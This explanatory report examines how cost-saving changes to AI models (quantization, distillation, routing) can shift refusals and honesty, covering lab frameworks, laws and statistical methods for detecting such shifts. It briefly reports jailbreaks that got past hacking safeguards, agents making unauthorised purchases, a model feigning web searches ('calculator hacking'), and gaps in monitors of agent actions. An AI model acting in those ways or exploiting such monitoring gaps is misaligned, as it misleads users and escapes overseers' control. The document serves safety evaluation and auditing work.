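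How good a proxy this is depends on what the test measures. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 56%. In hacking, a program can check whether an exploit works, so parallel attempts could turn a rare success into a likely one. For refusals, the result depends on how the system chooses among the attempts. If the model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, a system that takes a majority vote among 16 attempts would almost never comply, but one that prefers the most detailed answer could comply 56% of the time. OpenAI's exception for cases where the risk might change is therefore essential, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI to judge when it applies.

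There was also a dispute about how OpenAI had handled the previous version, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is named after the ordinary reasoning model and uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline. Results from GPT-5.4 Thinking would be good evidence of what facts Pro knows, for instance, but weaker evidence of how well Pro can find a working attack.

Anthropic ran its main alignment tests for Fable 5 on Mythos 5. This is easier to defend, because the two differ only in their safeguards, which Anthropic covered in a smaller set of tests on Fable 5.

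### Testing with and without safeguards

A test of the model alone and a test of the whole product can give very different results. OpenAI measured what share of hacking tasks an attacker could complete with the best general-purpose jailbreak the company had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker completed 83.0% with blocking switched off, 10.0% with OpenAI's initial safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

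The zero applies only to that one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found other general-purpose jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a lab needs both kinds of test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, received several variants of the same model with different safeguards. One task asked for help getting round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the product's full safeguards, every variant always refused. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way.

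SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it got access. OpenAI sent updated variants on November 6, 11 days before the release, and the one without classifiers refused every request. Testing this late can therefore still change a model. SecureBio would have overstated the danger to the public if it had tested only the model, but testing only the finished product would have missed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared, leaving users with a single layer of protection.

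It also weakens one argument for reusing test results from earlier versions. In August, OpenAI published hacking scores from near-final versions of GPT-5.6, on the grounds that it had since added no training meant to improve hacking. That is a fair reason to expect the final version to have the same hacking ability. But refusals can evidently change a lot between an early variant and the final one, so a lab should measure them on the version it releases.

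Ordinary instructions are part of the configuration too. OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 agents caused unintended harm in simulated workplaces, such as by making an unauthorised purchase. It ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harm without the policy | Harm with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
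| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy more than halved the rate for the three older models, a larger effect than switching between any two of them. The policy is on by default, but someone who shortened it to save tokens could undo much of the benefit without changing the model, and the published result would no longer apply to the service.

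### What safeguards cost, and which models get them

OpenAI describes activation classifiers that monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity, but it doesn't mention Luna in that description. If a classifier detects a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. All three models have an older kind of classifier that scans the conversation and passes suspicious parts to a model that checks them more thoroughly.

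OpenAI says the three models have different safeguards because their capabilities differ, and that each model's safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't mention cost. Activation classifiers need relatively little extra computing to run, because they use values the model has already calculated. But OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each model, so adding one to Luna would take more work, and Luna is the least dangerous of the three.

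It is hard to tell how much protection Luna loses. In a deliberately difficult test, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous hacking cases. OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by model, so they don't show whether the system catches less on Luna.

A monitor that reads text costs more to run, and it adds the largest share to the running cost of cheap models. If the 100-fold gap between the prices of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna reflects their costs, a monitor that added 1% to the cost of running Astra would roughly double the cost of running Luna. So a company offering a very cheap model has a strong reason to use a cheaper monitor or check less of the model's output.

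Engineers can cut this cost by checking in two stages. If a quick first check costs c₁ per request, and a share f of requests goes on to a careful check that costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Suppose the quick check costs 1% as much as the answer itself, the careful one costs 25%, and 4% of requests go on to the careful check. Checking then costs an average of 1% + 0.04 × 25% = 2% as much as the answer, instead of 25%. But the quick check may pass something the careful one would have caught.

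*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version of Anthropic's system added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference. In early 2026, Anthropic described a successor with a first stage that needs little computing and examines the model's internal activations. The successor needed about a fortieth of the computing of a classifier that reads every full exchange, so expense is a poor reason to leave a model unprotected.

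OpenAI introduced its most extensive monitoring with GPT-6 Astra. Another model reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, and can pause or end the conversation if it finds serious misbehaviour. OpenAI says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. It accepts the extra compute because Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in hacking, so an unauthorised action by Astra could do great harm.

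This monitoring has gaps, mostly for technical reasons. It doesn't cover an older programming interface in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, OpenAI can't connect the separate steps of a task, so it can raise an alert but can't stop the agent. The monitor also runs alongside Astra instead of approving each step, so damage can happen before it reacts.

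OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 counterparts, whose card describes no such monitor for customers' use. If Sol and Luna don't have the monitor, OpenAI has put its most expensive protection on the model that could do the most damage. That is a reasonable priority, but that model may not be the most likely to misbehave. In the message-board test, GPT-6 Sol behaved worse than Astra.

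### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a safety framework that sets out when they will test for dangerous abilities. The EU and several US states have added legal duties. The table shows whether three kinds of cost-saving change would lead to a new assessment or report under the main frameworks and laws.

| Rules | Distilled model | Quantized version | Rerouted requests |
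|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | If unexpectedly capable | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | Only if earlier reports no longer apply |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | If notably more capable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Google's framework (2025) | If exceptionally capable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it poses systemic risk | If the risk changes materially | If the risk changes materially |
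| California's SB 53 | If it counts as a frontier model | If the change is substantial | Unlikely |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with distillation most directly. The second version, published in April 2025 and still linked in OpenAI's August 2026 card, covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys a model if they mean earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

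That last condition could in principle cover a cost-saving change that weakened a safeguard. If quantization made Astra much easier to jailbreak, OpenAI's report on its safeguards would no longer be accurate. But someone would first have to notice that the safeguard had weakened, and the framework doesn't require a new test after each efficiency change.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would carry out a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one it had assessed. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method, or six months' worth of improvements made after training. A quantized or pruned copy would meet neither condition. In 2026, Anthropic moved towards periodic risk reports, which could cover efficiency changes if Anthropic chose to include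 them.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on the company's most powerful models and any others that show an exceptional jump in ability. A cheaper Flash model could show such a jump, but a compressed copy of an existing model almost certainly wouldn't.

All three frameworks are designed to detect increases in a model's abilities, which suits their purpose of preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. But efficiency changes are more likely to alter a model's behavior while leaving its abilities the same or slightly reduced. A lab could therefore follow its framework exactly and never retest refusals or honesty after such a change.

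### What the laws require

The EU's rules come closest to covering changes in behaviour. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the July 2025 code of practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever the company does to it after the main training run, so a quantized version does not count as a new model that needs its own assessment.

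However, companies that sign the code must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what it has access to, such as tools). A cost-saving change that left a model's capabilities unchanged but made it much more willing to help with a cyberattack could therefore require an update.

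Under the code, companies should also describe the different versions of a model on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ. A company that applied this to precision and routing would have to record much of what system cards leave out. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see it. A company can also do less testing on a model if it can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, which would apply to many distilled models.

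California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize in it how they assessed catastrophic risks. A system card can serve as the report.

The law lets each large developer decide which modifications are substantial, but the developer must explain in its published framework how it decides. A developer could choose to report every change in precision or none, as long as it follows its own rule. It's also unclear whether the law covers distilled models. The count of training operations includes later changes to a model, but a student that starts from new weights isn't obviously a modified version of its teacher. If the student's own training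 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law may not apply to it at all.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on changes to bring it closer to California's law. If the final definition still includes that clause, the act will cover these distilled models from January 2027. The clause would not have covered quantization in any case, because quantizing a model isn't distillation and uses little computing.

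Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to a lab's records could compare the configuration the lab tested with the one it served, even if no rule required a new assessment. Whether auditors do this will depend on what they have to check. An audit limited to whether the company followed its own framework would miss whatever the framework doesn't cover.

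## How can anyone tell whether an efficiency change altered behaviour?

A lab can run the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and compare the answers one by one. A few thousand prompts are enough to detect a large change in a fairly common failure, but detecting a change in a rare failure can take hundreds of thousands. Outsiders can sometimes detect that a hosting company has altered an open model, though their tests mostly miss 8-bit quantization. With a closed model, they can only repeat tests they ran before the change.

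### Comparing answers one by one

A lab that wants to serve a quantized version of its model can check for changes in behaviour by running the same prompts through the original and the quantized version. The prompts include dangerous requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, jailbreaks, and agent tasks where testers can compare the agent's report with what it did. The lab uses the same settings for both versions, runs them on the software that will serve customers, and scores each answer for safety as well as quality.

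Kadadekar recommends running safety and quality tests in parallel, instead of testing safety only when quality looks suspicious. The study of quantized models examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two measures moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. This invented example uses 1,000 dangerous requests:

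| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 900 | 40 |
| Old version complies | 40 | 20 |

Each version refuses 940 of the 1,000 requests, so the refusal rate stays at 94%, but 80 answers have changed. Somebody should read those answers, because the new version is worse if it now helps with nerve gas and refuses to tell rude jokes. The lab should also run the old version twice on the same requests. If about 80 answers differ between those two runs, the randomness in choosing tokens could explain all the changes.

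Matching the answers also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the new version loses 60 refusals and gains 40, so its refusal rate falls to 92%. A standard method called McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = 20² / 100 = 4.

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance only 5% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of a real change. If the lab had used a different set of 1,000 prompts for each version, a two-point gap would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

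The lab has to grade both versions of the model the same way. For one quantized Mistral model, Kadadekar's keyword search and judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. A lab that switched graders between the two runs could easily mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

### How many prompts a test needs

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of prompts needed for each version is

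n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 1% to 2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

The same formula gives these results for other changes:

| Rise in failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
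| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

Detecting a doubling in the failure rate takes enough prompts to produce about 23 failures in the old version and 47 in the new one, however rare the failure is. The test in the last row may still be worth the effort, because if a service received a million dangerous requests a day, a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would mean 100 more harmful answers daily.

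Even if a model passes all n prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at 95% confidence. For a test of 1,000 prompts, that is about 0.3%.

Labs can sometimes use fewer prompts. If every prompt that failed before the change still fails after it, a matched test can detect a rise from 1% to 2% with about 780 prompts. A lab can also concentrate on risky conversations. If all failures come from 1% of conversations and a quick filter can identify them, a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% overall is a rise from 1% to 2% among those risky conversations, and testing 2,300 of them is enough to detect it. But this method misses any new failures in conversations that the filter classifies as safe.

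Testing many kinds of failure creates false alarms. A lab that checks 20 categories at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average. When OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, it used a looser 10% level and didn't correct for the number of categories. Only two changes were significant at that level: a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either could be noise, but a loose threshold makes sense if missing a real problem is worse than investigating a false alarm.

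### Cheaper screens

Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index is meant to help engineers with dozens of quantized versions of a model identify which ones most need full safety tests, based on the wording of their refusals. Models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. In Kadadekar's experiments, versions that stopped refusing many requests also tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings when they did refuse.

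The index is a weighted sum of four changes from the original model:

index = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄.

The four d terms measure changes in the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly refusals are spread across openings, and the average length of refusals. Each is scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the versions in the study. The weights, w, are larger for features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely.

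Versions that score 0.10 or more go on to full testing. Ten of the 45 altered versions were dangerous or nearly so, meaning that their quality held up fairly well while their refusals fell by at least 10 points. The index flagged all ten and left 23 versions in the low-risk group.

The index detected all ten cases, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same 45 versions used to test it. Recalculating the weights with each version left out in turn gave the same result, but Kadadekar still chose the features and cutoff using the full set. Kadadekar says anyone using the index on another system should recalibrate it first.

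A simpler measure, the change in the proportion of distinct openings, caught nine of the ten and cleared the same number of versions. The index mostly saves work on grading and on the other safety tests, because someone still has to run dangerous prompts on every version to collect its refusals.

Examining the model's internals was a less effective way to detect lost refusals. Kadadekar measured the direction in the model's internal values that earlier research had linked to refusing. It barely changed in any quantized version tested (similarity stayed above 0.97 out of 1), even though some versions had lost most of their refusals. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this happened in harmless versions as well as dangerous ones.

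### Replaying real conversations

Prompts that a lab writes or selects may not resemble what its customers ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the forecasting method that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol to address this problem. The new model rewrites the last answer in each of a random sample of past conversations. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders examine real conversations to check the forecast.

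The replays also look like ordinary use. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of samples from each traditional evaluation. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replay than in a traditional evaluation just because it recognises a test.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts did in seven. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2.

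In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported a much smaller median error of 1.2 times for disallowed content. That figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so it measures how faithfully the replay reproduces the product. The error in forecasting a new model's behaviour could be larger.

A lab could test an efficiency change the same way, by replaying one set of conversations through the old and new configurations of the same model and comparing the answers. OpenAI already compares two replays when it forecasts a new model's behaviour, so that errors common to both largely cancel out.

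The replay works only if it runs on the software that serves customers. Williams and colleagues suspect that their largest errors arose because their replays generated text with a different system from the one in production. They say they have since fixed this. A replay on separate software would have missed the faults that Anthropic found on its servers in 2025. A replay would also miss the effect of a new compaction method if it showed the model the full history instead of the summary a customer's agent would get.

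Efficiency changes are usually meant to change behaviour very little, and the replay method has done worst on small changes. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat a simple guess of "no change" in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Comparing two replays of the same model should be more accurate, because part of the error was a fixed bias. Even then, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

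### Testing a hosted model from outside

Many companies host open models developed by others, and they can save money by serving a quantized version without telling users. An outsider can check by running the published weights and comparing the answers with the host's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose doing this with ordinary prompts, which a dishonest host would find hard to recognise as a test.

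For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy then scores each answer by how unexpected its tokens are. The host's answer gets a rank,

r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the range. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the host is almost certainly running something different.

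Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, and scored each test by its average detection rate over that range. The highest possible score is 1, and a test that only raised false alarms would score about 0.05. The table compares their test with an earlier one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which checks how closely two sets of answers match, character by character.

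| What the host changed | Rank test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| A hidden prompt that jailbreaks the model | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests are good at detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt and poor at detecting 8-bit quantization. Fortunately, 8-bit versions have usually preserved refusal behaviour fairly well. But the tests could also miss a host that sent only some requests to a 4-bit version, which might refuse much less often.

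*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several other tests and how a host could defeat them.

| Test | Result | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Correct about size or precision less than 5% of the time | Give it a false name in the system prompt |
| Train a classifier on its writing | About 50% accuracy on 8-bit versions, the same as guessing | Serve an 8-bit version |
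| Run a maths benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 88.4 originally and 87.5 at 8 bits | Send known test questions to the real model |
| Gao and colleagues' test | No better than chance with 20% of answers from an 8-bit model | Use the cheaper model for a fraction of requests |
| Compare token probabilities | The most sensitive of these tests | Stop publishing the probabilities |

Checking for identical answers doesn't work either. Even when Cai and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely token, answers from hosting companies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

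A stronger check is to run the model on special hardware that can certify which software and weights are in use. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. The host has to agree to use the hardware, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services running Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 did not match Meta's published weights. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly tested Llama 3.2 3B on two hosts, and their test flagged a difference in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita, compared with only 9% when they ran the same model on a different chip in their own lab.

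Different software or settings can also change a model's output, so a difference doesn't prove that a host made a cost-saving change. The earlier test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the detection rate to 21%.

Developers of open models also check the companies that host them. Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts, then compares when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right format. This can catch faults that break agents, but a host could pass even if its version of the model refuses harmful requests less reliably.

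### From the same model to the same safety

If a hosted model passes a sensitive identity test, the developer's safety results for the weights probably apply to it. They may not apply to the whole service, because the host's safeguards may differ from the developer's. A failed test shows that something changed, but not whether the model became more or less safe. The rank test also used only the first 30 tokens of each answer, which usually covers the point where a model refuses or complies, but not an agent's final report on its work.

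Outsiders can learn about safety directly only by sending prompts that test it. Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private data. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time. These are weak forecasts of real use, but an outsider without the model's weights could still replay the same conversations before and after a suspected change and compare the answers.

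### The retest of o3 after a price cut

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%. It said it had made the serving software more efficient and was offering the "same exact model—just cheaper". ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, retested o3 and saw no difference from its original results, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*.

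The retest is some evidence that OpenAI didn't swap the model, but Digitpatrox overstates the result by concluding that it confirms this. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 at medium effort solved 53% of 100 private puzzles from the first version of the benchmark. If the retest also used 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize compared only the total scores, the retest had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 20 percentage points but could easily have missed a smaller one. On the harder second version, o3 had scored under 3%, so its score had almost no room to fall.

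Speed can affect these scores too. In the original test, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. A faster service might return more answers, which could hide a small loss of ability. The puzzles also don't measure refusals or honesty, so the retest provides no evidence about whether o3's alignment changed.

Sending 2,300 dangerous requests before the price cut and again afterwards, as a basic safety comparison, would have cost only about $110 for the output, at 1,000 tokens per answer. Such comparisons are hard for outsiders because they have to collect the first set of answers before the company makes a change, and companies often don't announce changes in advance.
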